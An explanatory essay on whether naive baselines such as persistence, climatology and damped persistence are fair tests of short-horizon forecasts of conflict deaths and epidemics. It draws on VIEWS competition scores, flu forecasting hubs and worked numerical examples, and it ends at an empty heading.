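# Are naive baselines a fair test of short-horizon event forecasts, and when does a forecast beat persistence?

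## Event counts, short horizons and the forecast of no change

A persistence forecast predicts that the next value in a series will equal the last one observed. If armed conflict killed 40 people in a country last month, the persistence forecast for next month is 40. Forecasters use this rule as a yardstick because it requires no theory of war and no data beyond a single number. A statistical model of conflict deaths, protests or hospital admissions is worth building for forecasting only if its predictions are more accurate than persistence. Forecasters call fixed rules that use only past counts naive baselines. Persistence is the simplest of these; others use a long-run average or a whole year of past values.

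The 40 deaths are an event count, which is the number of events, deaths or cases that a dataset records for one place over one period. The place may be a country, a province or a square on a map, and the period may be a day, a week or a month. The forecast origin is the date of the last data that a forecast may use, and the horizon is the time from that date to the period being forecast. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) uses much the same terms.

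Forecast horizons are often longer than they sound because data arrive late. The conflict forecasting project VIEWS held a competition with a deadline of 30 September 2020, when the newest available counts were for August (Hegre, Vesco and Colaresi, *Lessons from an escalation prediction competition*, 2022). October was the next calendar month, but it was two months after the forecast origin, and March 2021, the last month of the contest, was seven months after it. A persistence forecast for October therefore had to repeat the August count.

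If y(t) is the count at the forecast origin t, the persistence forecast for h periods later is y(t) for every h. No method can do better on a random walk, in which each value equals the one before plus a random step, y(t+1) = y(t) + e(t), and the steps come from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. Upward and downward steps cancel on average, so the expected value at every future date is the present value. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that a model that beats persistence on such a series has done so by luck. They name share prices and wind speeds as series that come close to a random walk. Event counts are less like one, because a count cannot fall below zero and a war that has killed thousands in a month may stop altogether. A better model could therefore beat persistence by more than luck. Over a short enough period, though, many counts change so little that persistence is hard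 to beat.

Some forecasters predict the change in a count instead of its level. Persistence then means predicting zero, the no-change forecast. The 2020 competition used change as its target, defined as ln(Y + 1) for the month being predicted minus ln(Y + 1) for the month at the forecast origin, where Y is the number of deaths. One is added because zero has no logarithm. On this scale, rises from 0 deaths to 1 and from 40 to 81 are the same size, ln 2 or about 0.69, and a country that stays at 40 has a change of zero.

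Whether a horizon is short depends on how far the series can move before the target period arrives, rather than on a fixed number of days. Suppose the correlation between one count and the next is 0.74 and shrinks by the same factor with each further step. It is 0.55 two steps ahead and 0.16 six steps ahead, where the last count is of little use for prediction. On social media, the correlation fades over days. In *Experimental Evaluation of Baselines for Forecasting Social Media Timeseries*, Ng, Mubang and colleagues (2022) predicted hourly activity on Twitter and YouTube around the Venezuelan crisis of 2019 and two Chinese investment programmes. Their version of persistence copied the latest stretch of the series forward, hour by hour. It was a strong competitor for the next day, but they judged it less useful over longer windows for topics driven by outside events.

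Epidemic forecasters usually work one to four weeks ahead. FluSight, the flu forecasting exercise of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, used this range in the two winters that *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* covers. Conflict forecasters typically work one to six months ahead, but teams in the second VIEWS competition forecast three to fourteen months ahead, using data up to April 2024 to forecast each month from July 2024 to June 2025.

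### The conflict records and VIEWS

Much of the evidence on persistence and event counts comes from conflict research, and most of that evidence relies on two datasets. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), at Uppsala University in Sweden, records deaths in organised violence. Its global event data run from 1989 to 2025 and include an incident only if an organised actor used armed force and at least one person died as a direct result (Högbladh 2026, *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook*). Each event has a low, a best and a high estimate of deaths, and VIEWS forecasts the best estimate. Between annual releases, UCDP publishes a provisional monthly version, and coders later remove some events and add others. The last observed count, which persistence repeats, can therefore change after the forecast is made.

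ACLED, the other main source, has no such threshold and includes battles in which nobody died. It publishes weekly data on political violence and demonstrations in every country. A month with twenty bloodless clashes and ten peaceful protests is recorded as zero in UCDP's data and as thirty events in ACLED's. ACLED's forecasting tool, CAST, predicts the number of violent events, not deaths, in each of the next six four-week periods. According to ACLED's *CAST methodology*, the tool covers countries and their provinces, with new predictions every week.

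The Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS) is a joint project of the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University. Every month it forecasts deaths in state-based conflict, meaning conflict in which at least one side is a government, up to three years ahead. Its units are the country-month (one country in one month) and the grid-cell-month (one cell of about 55 by 55 kilometres in one month). Its forecasts can differ greatly from persistence. PRIO (2025) reported that in late 2025 the model projected 28,300 deaths in Ukraine for 2026, when the count for 2025 had already reached 59,600. The projection allowed for the possibility of the war ending, which a persistence forecast cannot do. PRIO added that the system's forecasts tend to be conservative.

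### Zeros, extremes and clusters

Most values in these series are zero. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) reports that 87% of country-months and 99% of grid-cell-months in the UCDP data that VIEWS uses have no deaths. If 13% of country-months have deaths, at most 26% of consecutive pairs of months can include one of them, even if no two of those months are adjacent. In the other 74% or more, zero follows zero and persistence is exactly right. For grid cells, the same reasoning gives at least 98%.

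The share of zeros depends on the length of the period over which deaths are counted. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), a paper on a new forecasting model, counts 77 countries, or 40%, with at least one conflict death from August 2024 to July 2025. That leaves 60% at zero for the year, compared with 87% for a month. The two figures cover different years and probably different kinds of violence (the yearly one includes some 10,000 deaths in Mexico, where drug cartels do much of the fighting), but a longer period will have fewer zeros.

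Zeros also have different causes. *Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Conflict Occurrence and Fatalities in Ethiopia* (2025), a statistical study, separates "structural" zeros, which come from types of events that do not kill people, from zeros where people could have died but did not. It puts about 62% of the events without deaths in the structural group. Similarly, a country at peace for a century and one where two armies face each other across a river may both have had no deaths last month, and the persistence forecast for both is zero.

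A few values, however, are enormous. Ukraine had 57,166 deaths in the same twelve months to July 2025, more than three times the next highest toll, 17,427 in Israel and Palestine together. Uppsala University's *UCDP: record number of conflicts between states* (2026) attributes about 62% of the world's battle-related deaths in calendar year 2025 to the war between Russia and Ukraine. Values this large can dominate an error averaged across countries. Ukraine's toll comes to about 4,760 deaths a month, so a forecast that misses it by a tenth is off by 476, nearly twelve times the entire toll of the country with 40 deaths.

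Statisticians call such data overdispersed because the counts vary far more than they would if deaths came independently at a steady rate. In that case, the counts would follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so an average of 10 deaths would have a standard deviation of about 3. The Ethiopian study instead fitted a negative binomial distribution, whose variance is the mean plus the squared mean divided by a "size" parameter. It estimated that parameter at 0.52, which gives a standard deviation of about 14 for the same average. Fujita, Shinomoto and Rocha (2016), in *Correlations and forecast of death tolls in the Syrian conflict*, found that daily deaths in Syria followed a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the count follows a bell curve and the count itself has a long tail of days with very high death tolls.

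High values also come in runs. Fujita and colleagues found strong correlations between deaths on consecutive days and between cities, so heavy losses in one place tended to precede heavy losses there and elsewhere. For Ethiopia, the estimated correlation over time was 0.74 for the number of deaths and 0.55 for whether anyone died. The scale of violence once it had begun was therefore more predictable than its occurrence, but one country is too little evidence for a general rule. Some models include this clustering directly. In a Hawkes process, each event raises the rate of further events, and the effect decays over time. Seismologists use the process to model earthquakes, and Ng and colleagues tried it on social media data.

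Where there is violence to predict, persistence works mainly because violence clusters, and it fails mostly when a cluster starts or ends. Suppose a country's monthly deaths run 0, 0, 0, 40, 45, 38, 0, 0. Predicting each month from the one before produces errors of 0, 0, 40, 5, 7, 38 and 0. These errors total 90 deaths, of which 78 come from the month when the fighting started and the month when it stopped. Those are the months that governments and aid agencies most want to know about in advance. Hegre, Vesco and Colaresi said they held the 2020 competition because existing models, though more elaborate, also tended to fail when violence escalated sharply or died away.

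### From weather and economics to conflict

Meteorologists were testing forecasts against persistence long before any of these datasets existed. The Glossary of Meteorology's entry *persistence forecast* recommends it as a standard of comparison, especially for very short projections. Meteorologists also define "skill" as a forecast's accuracy relative to an unskilled reference, such as chance, persistence or the long-run average for the season, which they call climatology. The World Meteorological Organization's Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research still uses that definition. By 1992, when Allan Murphy published *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, meteorologists had known for more than thirty years under what conditions persistence is more accurate than climatology, and under what conditions it is less accurate. Murphy complained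 that this knowledge had hardly affected how they checked their forecasts.

Economists began comparing forecasts with naive baselines when they started building large models of national economies. In *A Test of an Econometric Model for the United States, 1921-1947*, Christ (1951) revised Lawrence Klein's system of sixteen equations, estimated it on data up to 1947 and checked it against 1948, treating prediction as the ultimate test of such a model. Later evaluations of quarterly models compared each model's error with the errors of two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the latest change would repeat. Economists regarded these rules as a minimum standard of performance.

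In 2010 Ward, Greenhill and Bakke showed that decades of statistical work on civil war, tested only on the data used to fit it, had not materially improved predictions over a very simple model. Researchers have since made testing on unseen data routine, and simple rules still do well. Hegre and colleagues report that most models in the 2020 competition did worse than the no-change forecast on common error measures. In the second competition, according to PRIO, a VIEWS benchmark built only from past counts led both the country and the grid-cell rankings in February 2025. Against flu forecasting's own baseline, 6 of 23 models did better in the winter of 2021–22, and 12 of 18 did a year later.

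These results might mean that conflict and epidemics are close to unpredictable at short range, or that the models are poor, but they might equally be due to how the forecasts are compared. The first question is therefore whether the comparison is fair. Persistence gets many zeros right just by repeating the last count, and whether it deserves credit for them depends on what the forecast is for. A modeller can also make the comparison unfair by choosing a weak baseline that is easy to beat. Hewamalage and colleagues say they regularly find inadequate benchmarks in papers at leading AI conferences, including some that won prizes.

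The second question is what counts as beating persistence. A model may have a smaller average error because it did well on one large war, even though persistence was closer in most other countries. It may beat persistence in one year but not the next. It may also be slightly less accurate in quiet months but predict an outbreak that persistence was bound to miss.

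## The main naive baselines and how far apart they are

Forecasters can choose among at least seven naive baselines, which can give very different forecasts from the same past counts. In an invented province, clashes over grazing land killed 0, 2, 6 and 4 people in the four quarters of the first year, 0, 4, 12 and 8 in the second, and 4, 12, 28 and 16 in the third. The table shows each baseline's forecast for the first quarter of the fourth year and its error if the fighting nearly stops (2 deaths) or continues (20 deaths).

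| Baseline | Rule | Forecast | Error if 2 die | Error if 20 die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Repeat the last count | 16 | 14 | 4 |
| All-zero | Predict no deaths anywhere | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| Recent average | Average the last four counts | 15 | 13 | 5 |
| Seasonal repetition | Repeat the count from the same quarter a year earlier | 4 | 2 | 16 |
| Climatology | Average all past counts | 8 | 6 | 12 |
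| Damped persistence | Move the last count part of the way (here half) to the long-run average | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Recent-history distribution | Give each of the last four counts an equal chance | 4, 12, 16 or 28 | 8.25 | 4.25 |

The errors in the last row are continuous ranked probability scores (CRPS). The CRPS scores a whole distribution and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number. Persistence has the smallest error of the seven if 20 people die and the largest if 2 die. For any single number between 2 and 20, the errors for these two outcomes add up to 18, so a forecaster who thinks both equally likely cannot reduce the expected error by choosing a different number. The errors of the recent-history distribution add up to 12.5.

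The all-zero forecast needs no data and does well where most counts are zero. An average of recent counts smooths out chance variation. If counts vary independently around a steady level with variance V, persistence has a mean squared error of 2V, because the last count and the next one each add variance V. An average of the last k counts has an error of V(1 + 1/k), or 1.25V when k is four. But the average responds more slowly than persistence when the level shifts.

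Climatology can mean an average over all past periods or only over the same season. *What can we learn from 100,000 freshwater forecasts*, which evaluates a forecasting contest for lakes and rivers, used a seasonal baseline, the average for the same date in earlier years. In the invented province, the average of past first quarters is 1.3 deaths, compared with 8 for all quarters. Seasonal repetition uses only the value from the same quarter last year, so it reflects a recent rise in violence but also any chance variation in that quarter.

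*A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* reports that the team planned to use only persistence as its reference, then saw a need for simple but less naive baselines and added two. One extended the latest growth rate, and the other was exponential smoothing, an average that gives older values less and less weight. In the province, deaths fell from 28 to 16 in the last quarter, so the growth-rate rule would give about 9 for the next.

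### More than one persistence forecast

Two forecasters who both use persistence can produce different forecasts, because a probability forecast also needs a spread around the last count. In its flu and COVID-19 forecasting exercises, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention bases that spread on the size of past weekly changes. *Evaluating the roles of weather and bird dynamics*, a study of West Nile virus that borrowed this baseline, describes a method that takes the latest count as the median, adds past week-to-week changes with both plus and minus signs, and cuts off anything below zero. In the invented province, the changes from quarter to quarter were as large as 16, so this method would produce a range from 0 to 32. VIEWS instead draws from a Poisson distribution whose mean is the last count. For a count of 16, the standard deviation is 4, and nearly all the probability lies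 between about 8 and 24. When the last count is zero, the VIEWS version assigns zero probability to any deaths.

Forecasters also have to decide what counts as the last observed value. Economists often forecast the monthly average of a daily price and use last month's average as the no-change forecast. *The New Benchmark for Forecasts of the Real Price of Crude Oil* (2020), from the Bank of Canada, shows that this is the wrong comparison if the daily price is unpredictable. The best no-change forecast is then the last daily price, because a monthly average is already about two weeks out of date. Switching to the last daily price can improve accuracy by as much as 45% in theory, so a model could beat the usual baseline without being able to predict price changes. Conflict forecasters face the same problem. If a ceasefire begins on the 25th, the month's total is still high, and a monthly persistence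 forecast will repeat it. But they could not simply use the last day's deaths instead, because daily deaths are much noisier than daily oil prices.

### When persistence loses to the long-run average

How persistence compares with climatology depends mostly on the correlation r between the last observed count, X, and the count to be forecast, Y. If the series is stationary, meaning that its mean and variance V do not change over time, the mean squared error of persistence is the average of (Y − X)², which equals 2V(1 − r). Climatology always predicts the mean, so its mean squared error is V. Persistence therefore beats climatology only if r is greater than 0.5.

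A damped forecast, m + a(X − m), keeps a fraction a of the last count's distance from the mean. Its error, V(1 + a² − 2ar), is smallest when a equals r. The error is then V(1 − r²), which is never larger than the error of persistence or of the mean. The correlation between consecutive quarters in the invented province is about 0.48, which is why the damped forecast in the table moves the last count halfway to the mean.

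| Correlation r | Error of persistence | Error of the mean | Error of damped persistence | Gain of damping over persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20V | V | 0.19V | 5% |
| 0.8 | 0.40V | V | 0.36V | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1.00V | V | 0.75V | 25% |
| 0.2 | 1.60V | V | 0.96V | 40% |
| 0 | 2.00V | V | 1.00V | 50% |

The gain in the last column is (1 − r)/2. A model can achieve all of it by pulling the last count towards the average, without any information about politics, troop movements or the weather. At a correlation of 0.5, a reported 25% improvement on persistence may come entirely from this adjustment. Allan Murphy set out these comparisons for meteorologists in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*. The combination is the hardest of the three to beat because it is at least as accurate as either of its parts.

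If the correlation between consecutive months is 0.74 and fades at a constant rate as the horizon lengthens, it drops below 0.5 between the second month and the third. From then on, persistence is worse than the mean, and by the fourteenth month its squared error is almost twice as large. Persistence can also worsen within weeks. In *Assessing the Utility of Over‐The‐Counter Medication to Track Influenza Season Timing*, the national persistence forecast for flu in South Africa had a root mean squared error of 0.47 one week ahead and more than 1.0 by the fourth week, so its squared error grew at least 4.5 times. Under the formula above, a fall in the correlation from 0.95 to about 0.77 would be enough to cause this increase.

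Climate forecasters build this fading into the baseline. Barnston and colleagues (2010) describe seasonal forecasts in which the sea surface outside the tropics starts with last month's departure from normal, which then decays with an "e-folding time" of three months, leaving 37% after three months and 14% after six. Lloyd-Hughes and colleagues (2004) discuss a similar rule for El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. The rule combines persistence, the latest monthly trend and climatology. Knaff and Landsea developed it in 1997 as a "no skill" control, so a physical model of the ocean has to beat this combination before its makers can claim skill.

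Conflict data fit these formulas less well than sea temperatures do. In the invented province, average deaths per quarter rose from 3 in the first year to 6 in the second and 15 in the third. An average over all three years lags behind that rise, so persistence does better against the average than the formula implies. Forecasters must also estimate the mean and the correlation from past data, and a few years of a new war may not be enough to do either well.

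Pooling countries can also mislead. Suppose one country loses about 10 people a month and another about 1,000, and each country's departures from its own average are unrelated from one month to the next. Across both countries, the correlation between consecutive months is close to one, and persistence easily beats forecasting the overall average of 505 for both. But persistence has twice the squared error of a forecast that uses each country's own average. A high correlation in a worldwide dataset may therefore show only that some countries are much more violent than others.

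### The VIEWS benchmarks for countries

Hegre and colleagues tested several naive baselines for the second VIEWS competition by forecasting every month from 2018 to 2023, using data through October of the year before. Persistence repeated the October count in all twelve months. The recent-history distribution, which VIEWS calls "conflictology", gave equal weight to each of the country's last twelve monthly counts. The global sample drew values at random from all countries over the past twenty years, so it gave Iceland and Ukraine the same forecast. The scores are average CRPS per country-month, and lower is better.

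| Year | Persistence | All-zero | Global sample | Recent-history distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 20.17 | 24.13 | 23.58 | 14.48 |
| 2019 | 9.48 | 23.02 | 22.46 | 9.15 |
| 2020 | 23.70 | 32.04 | 31.42 | 21.34 |
| 2021 | 85.61 | 87.34 | 86.63 | 76.85 |
| 2022 | 131.02 | 120.97 | 120.25 | 124.00 |
| 2023 | 678.96 | 53.54 | 52.72 | 50.36 |
| Average | 158.16 | 56.84 | 56.17 | 49.36 |

On average, persistence scored almost three times as badly as the all-zero forecast, which predicts no deaths anywhere, but it did better in four of the six years. The recent-history distribution beat persistence every year, though only narrowly in 2019. Hegre and colleagues write in both the preprint and the published article that persistence did worse than the all-zero forecast in every year from 2021 to 2023, but by their own scores it was slightly ahead in 2021.

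The recent-history distribution had the best average score, although the all-zero forecast and the global sample both beat it in 2022. VIEWS added it after the contest began, on the scoring committee's advice, and did not use it as a formal standard because the teams had not known about it from the start. Two contestants, Drauz and Becker, had already entered a forecast that worked the same way, with the number of past months tuned to each country and horizon.

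These were not short-horizon tests, because the October count was already three months old in January and fourteen months old by the following December. A persistence forecast for November might have done much better against the same alternatives, but we can't tell from these scores.

How the baselines compare also depends on the score. Besides CRPS, VIEWS computed a log score, which depends only on how much probability a forecast gives to the range of counts that contains the true one. Persistence beat the all-zero forecast on the log score in every year, including 2023, when it scored 1.12 against 1.61 (lower is again better). A few very large misses can greatly worsen an average CRPS, while the version of the log score that VIEWS used limits the penalty for any one miss.

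### What went wrong in 2023

The size of the 2023 persistence error suggests that it came mostly from high death counts in October 2022. The CRPS of a zero forecast equals the number of deaths, so the all-zero score means that countries averaged 53.54 deaths a month in 2023, or some 10,000 worldwide across about 190 countries. The persistence errors add up to about 129,000 a month. Even if every death in 2023 had occurred where persistence predicted none, the October 2022 counts would have had to total about 119,000 to produce errors that large.

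Only the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region was big enough to explain why persistence failed in 2023. PRIO reported that it caused more than 100,000 battle-related deaths in 2022, compared with more than 81,000 in Ukraine. *Trends in state-based armed conflict, 1946–2022* (Obermeier, Strand and Berry, 2023) puts Ethiopia's share of the world total at nearly half. The grid-cell scores also point to Ethiopia, because persistence failed there in 2023 too and the VIEWS grid covered only Africa and the Middle East, which rules out Ukraine. The Ethiopian government and the Tigrayan leadership signed a peace agreement on 2 November 2022, two days after the forecast's data ended. Persistence therefore repeated October's wartime death toll throughout 2023, when the war was over.

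However, counts made at the time were far below 100,000 deaths for Ethiopia that October. ACLED (2022) recorded 398, and UCDP's own early count ranked the Ethiopian government's war third among that month's state-based conflicts, behind Ukraine and Somalia. UCDP must have added most of the deaths later. Its coders may have entered losses from a longer period under October, since that month alone seems to hold nearly all of Ethiopia's toll for the year. VIEWS used the final data for its test years, but a persistence forecast issued in November 2022 would have repeated a much smaller number. Most of the score of 678.96 therefore probably reflects a figure that no forecaster had at the time.

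The recent-history distribution avoided a large penalty, scoring 50.36, because October 2022 was only one of its twelve values. When the other eleven are close to the outcome, one distant value adds only about 1/144 of the CRPS penalty for predicting that value with certainty. For a miss of 120,000 deaths, the added penalty is about 830.

### Grid cells

On the grid, where 99% of cell-months have no deaths, the all-zero forecast is very hard to beat. The scores are again average CRPS.

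| Baseline | Average, 2018–2023 | 2023 only |
|---|---|---|
| All-zero | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Global sample | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Last 12 months, cell and its neighbours | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Last 12 months, cell only | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Persistence | 2.15 | 9.75 |

At the cell level, persistence lost to the all-zero forecast in all six years, although it won in four of them at the country level. An army that moves 60 kilometres up a road may leave the national death toll unchanged, but the deaths now fall in a different cell. Suppose a cell has 10 deaths in October and 10 in just one month of the following year. The all-zero forecast has a total error of 10. Persistence carries the October figure forward, so it is right in the one violent month and wrong by about 10 in each of the other eleven, for a total error of about 110.

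Adding the neighbouring cells helped the recent-history distribution, partly because it diluted extreme values. With eight neighbours, a cell has 108 past values instead of 12, so one terrible month counts for much less. Hegre and colleagues called this version considerably better than the all-zero forecast in the preprint, but only better in the published article. The two tie at 0.45 on CRPS, and this version does better on the other two scores that VIEWS computed. The global sample is almost the same forecast as all-zero, since 99.5% of the values it draws from are zeros.

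### Ten baselines for flu and COVID-19

Stapper and Funk's 2025 study *Mind the Baseline* tested the effect of the baseline more directly. It applied ten kinds of baseline to forecasts from the COVID-19 and influenza forecast hubs, which collect predictions from many research groups in a common format. On the same flu forecasts, 10% of the models beat the hardest baseline and 93% beat the easiest. The number of models that beat FluSight's own baseline in a given winter therefore depends partly on which baseline its organisers chose.

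Stapper and Funk also drew up criteria for a suitable baseline, and none of the ten baselines met all of them. One difficulty was that a well-calibrated baseline was not necessarily accurate. A forecast is well calibrated if events it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Hegre and colleagues expected the VIEWS global sample, for example, to be well calibrated for the world as a whole but very poor for individual countries, because it includes the right share of wars but doesn't indicate where they are.

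Some baselines also changed the order of the models, because teams do not all forecast the same weeks and places. Dividing every model's score by the same number cannot change the ranking, but an evaluator who compares each model with the baseline on only the forecasts that model made will divide by different numbers. If one team skips the peak of an epidemic and another forecasts it, a baseline that does badly at the peak makes the second team's relative score look better. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, an evaluation covering 32 countries, lists the choice of baseline among its limitations and says that the right choice for epidemics is not obvious.

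## What would make a naive baseline a fair opponent

If 10% of flu models beat one baseline and 93% beat another, evaluators need a reason to choose between the baselines that does not depend on those results. Researchers who call a baseline unfair may mean that the model had information the baseline could not use, such as a later count. They may mean that the baseline was too easy to beat because no serious forecaster would have relied on it. Or they may accept the baseline as a reasonable forecast but deny that beating it proves what the modeller claims.

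Whether a baseline is fair depends on the claim being tested. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on company data, agents forecast a company's total base pay for couriers in June, with a median error of 1.57%. The same forecasts received an average grade of 84.7 when the evaluators used a no-change forecast as the reference, and 6.0 when they used the finance department's plan, which had a far narrower range of uncertainty. The high grade supports the claim that the agents improved on repeating the last figure, but not that the company could do without its planners. *When a High Score Is an Illusion* (2026) starts from the similar point that repeating last week's sales can be a useful forecast for a shop, so an evaluator has to specify what a comparison with it measures.

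Some evaluators therefore use more than one reference. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026) uses climatology as a floor, below which a climate model has shown no skill, and the median score of existing climate models as a measure of what the field can already do. The guidelines in *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research* recommend that forecasters justify their choice of comparator and, if published models have already improved significantly on simple ones, compare new forecasts with the published models. Beating persistence would be worth reporting for a new disease but is a modest claim for flu, which many teams have forecast for years.

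### The argument for the test

The usual argument for testing models against persistence is that past counts are free to use, so a model that cannot improve on them adds no accuracy and is not worth its cost.

Most forecasters get past counts for free only because UCDP and ACLED pay people to compile them. Croicu and von der Maase (2025) note in *From Newswire to Nexus* that even provisional conflict data appear at least a few weeks after the events. A model that works directly from news reports can produce a forecast during those weeks, when persistence has no new count to repeat, so it could be worth running even if it were no more accurate than persistence.

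A model with a larger error than persistence can still add accuracy, because its errors may partly cancel those of persistence. Suppose that persistence has a mean squared error of V, a model has 1.5V, and their errors are unbiased and uncorrelated. The average of the two forecasts has a mean squared error of (V + 1.5V)/4, or 0.625V, which is 37.5% lower than that of persistence alone. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, which is more realistic when both forecasts miss the same outbreaks, the reduction is about 7%. An evaluator can test whether a model adds accuracy by comparing forecasts based on past counts alone with forecasts based on past counts and the model together.

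Whether a model is worth building also depends on what people want from it. In a typical month about 165 of some 190 countries have no conflict deaths, and persistence predicts zero for all of them, so it can't help an aid agency decide which of those countries to watch. A model that predicts three deaths in one quiet country and 0.1 in another ranks them, but its average error will be larger than that of persistence if both stay quiet. A model may also give useful warnings despite its false alarms, or help people understand why violence occurs. But a modeller who claims one of these benefits still has to demonstrate it, and simple rules can provide a test here too, such as ranking the quiet countries by total deaths over the past ten years.

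### When persistence is too weak or too strong

Persistence is too weak a baseline when the last count is out of date or unusual. Suppose about 10 people die each month in a province until a bomb kills 300. Persistence predicts 300 deaths for the following month, when 12 people die, so it misses by 288. A model that predicts 10 misses by 2, but the median of the last twelve months would have given the same forecast, and damped persistence would also have reduced the error. Reporting only the comparison with persistence would therefore show only that the model can predict a normal month.

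In other cases the baseline lacks information that any person would have. *Argo-Bench* included 44 series for December, when holidays raise activity, but the company's records covered only one year, so no rule could learn the seasonal rise from them. The no-change forecast's 80% ranges contained the true value in 15 of the 44 series (34%), while the agents' ranges did so in 43%. Any advantage the agents had presumably came from general knowledge about December. Such an advantage is fair evidence that the agents are useful, but not that they found a pattern in the company's data.

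Persistence is also impossible to beat in a country that stays at peace throughout the test, because it is right every month. Adding a hundred such countries to a test shows whether a model raises false alarms, but not how well it forecasts wars. If an evaluator instead keeps only the months in which the count changed, persistence is wrong every time.

The way questions are selected can make an uninformed guess score well. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) tests language models on questions about simulated worlds. For one set of 750 questions, its designers selected from across bands of probability, although the available questions clustered near 0% and 100%. A constant forecast of 50% beat all 24 models. The paper uses the Brier score to explain part of the problem. This score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it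 does not. Suppose events have an average probability of 20%, but the evaluator selects questions so that their probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. A forecaster who knows only the 20% average, and so always answers 20%, has an expected penalty, beyond what chance makes unavoidable, of 1/12 + (0.2 − 0.5)², or 0.173. Someone who always answers 50% has a penalty of 1/12, or 0.083. Correcting for the selection within the set made the constant forecast score worse, but it still beat every model. The correction could not remove all the effects of selection, because the designers had also used the probabilities to choose which questions to include.

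### Social scientists against three simple rules

Experts, too, can lose to simple rules. In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023), 86 teams of social scientists forecast twelve monthly series for the United States from May 2020 to April 2021, including life satisfaction, support for the two main parties, and racial and gender bias. The teams received 39 months of past data and could use any method. The organisers compared their forecasts with the historical average, a random walk and a straight-line trend.

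On average, the scientists were no more accurate than these rules. They significantly outperformed all three in only one of the twelve series, which measured openly stated bias about gender and careers. In a second round six months later, with 120 teams and more data, they outperformed all three in five series. For political polarisation, the straight line had about half the scientists' error. Teams that used past data did better than teams that relied on theory or intuition alone, and simpler statistical models did better than complex ones. Teams with members who had published on the subject were also more accurate.

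Beating all three rules is a harder test than beating any one of them, because nobody knows in advance which rule will do best. A forecaster who had to pick one in May 2020 would sometimes have picked badly. The scientists beat the average performance of the three rules in three series in the first round and seven in the second. In the second round, the rules' errors were about 1.4 times the scientists' overall, though the organisers considered this a small difference.

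The organisers also reported a score that divides each team's error by the average error of a random walk on the historical data. By that measure, the scientists did worse than the random walk in nine of the twelve series in the first round. But the organisers acknowledged that the random walk's errors came from the years before the pandemic, while the scientists' errors came from its first year. The score is therefore a poor test of whether the scientists could beat persistence, because it doesn't measure persistence's error during the same upheaval. The comparison with the three rules uses the same months for both. Still, most of these series measure attitudes and moods, which can't go from zero to thousands in a month as conflict deaths can.

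### Should conflict forecasters use only past violence?

In *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization*, Chadefaux and Schincariol (2025) argue that past counts should be more than a minimum standard for forecasters. They consider an autoregressive model, which predicts a series from its own recent values, the theoretically right tool for short-term conflict forecasting. Their reasons are that attacks provoke retaliation, armies need time to resupply, and each side adapts to what the other has just done. National income, population and type of government may affect a country's long-run risk of war, but they change too slowly to indicate whether next month will be worse than this one.

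Chadefaux and Schincariol tested this on UCDP deaths in about 50 countries, each with deaths in at least 50 months. They used random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the logarithm of deaths one month ahead. One model used deaths in each of the previous six months and the total for the previous year. Another added income per person, population, a score for the type of government and a measure of ethnic diversity. A third left out the six monthly counts. They trained the models on data up to the end of 2017, forecast each month of 2018, then retrained every year through 2024.

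| Data used | Mean absolute error (log deaths) | Compared with past deaths only |
|---|---|---|
| Past deaths only | 0.572 | |
| Past deaths and structural data | 0.571 | 0.2% lower |
| Structural data without monthly deaths | 0.742 | 30% higher |

If the logarithms are natural, an error of 0.572 means missing by a factor of about 1.8, and 0.742 means a factor of about 2.1. The 0.2% gain was not statistically significant, and the structural data slightly worsened the percentage error. Chadefaux and Schincariol report similar results three and six months ahead. The 30% gap probably understates the value of past violence, because the model in the last row still had the previous year's total deaths and relied on that variable more than any other.

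These results support a fitted model of past deaths, which is different from persistence. Chadefaux and Schincariol did not test the no-change forecast, so we don't know whether their model would have beaten it, but their illustration suggests that it should. They describe a series in which y(t) = ρy(t−1) + e(t), where ρ is between 0 and 1 and e(t) is random noise, and the best forecast for such a series is damped persistence, ρy(t−1). If they are right about conflict, beating persistence is too low a standard, and a modeller who adds new data should have to beat a fitted model of past counts.

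Other researchers have also found that structural data add little once a model has data on recent violence. Mittermaier and Gottwick (2026), in *The Role of Theory in Conflict Prediction*, forecast violence between communal groups in West Africa, using grid cells and three-month periods. They trained their models on 2012 to 2019 and tested them on 2020. Starting with population density and night-time lights, they improved the forecasts by adding either environmental data, such as rainfall and soil moisture, or governance data, such as trust in local leaders, though the environmental data helped more. But when the models also had data on past conflict, neither addition made a real difference, and rerunning the same model with different random numbers often changed the score more than the added data did. A researcher who had left out past conflict could have reported a success for either theory.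 The model in *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* also gave slow-moving structural variables little weight in its forecasts for Israel, Lebanon and Syria.

Poverty and bad government may still affect violence, but Mittermaier and Gottwick argue that past conflict already reflects these effects. If poor governance has raised a district's violence for ten years, the district's past counts already include that increase, so a measure of governance adds little to the model. They also argue that theory remains essential for interpreting a forecast, even where it does not improve accuracy. In a country without recent violence, however, past counts give no sign of danger, so a forecaster may have only other data to rely on. Chadefaux and Schincariol accept that their argument does not cover new conflicts, which their choice of countries largely excluded. They add that structural data have also predicted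 first outbreaks poorly.

### The case for news reports

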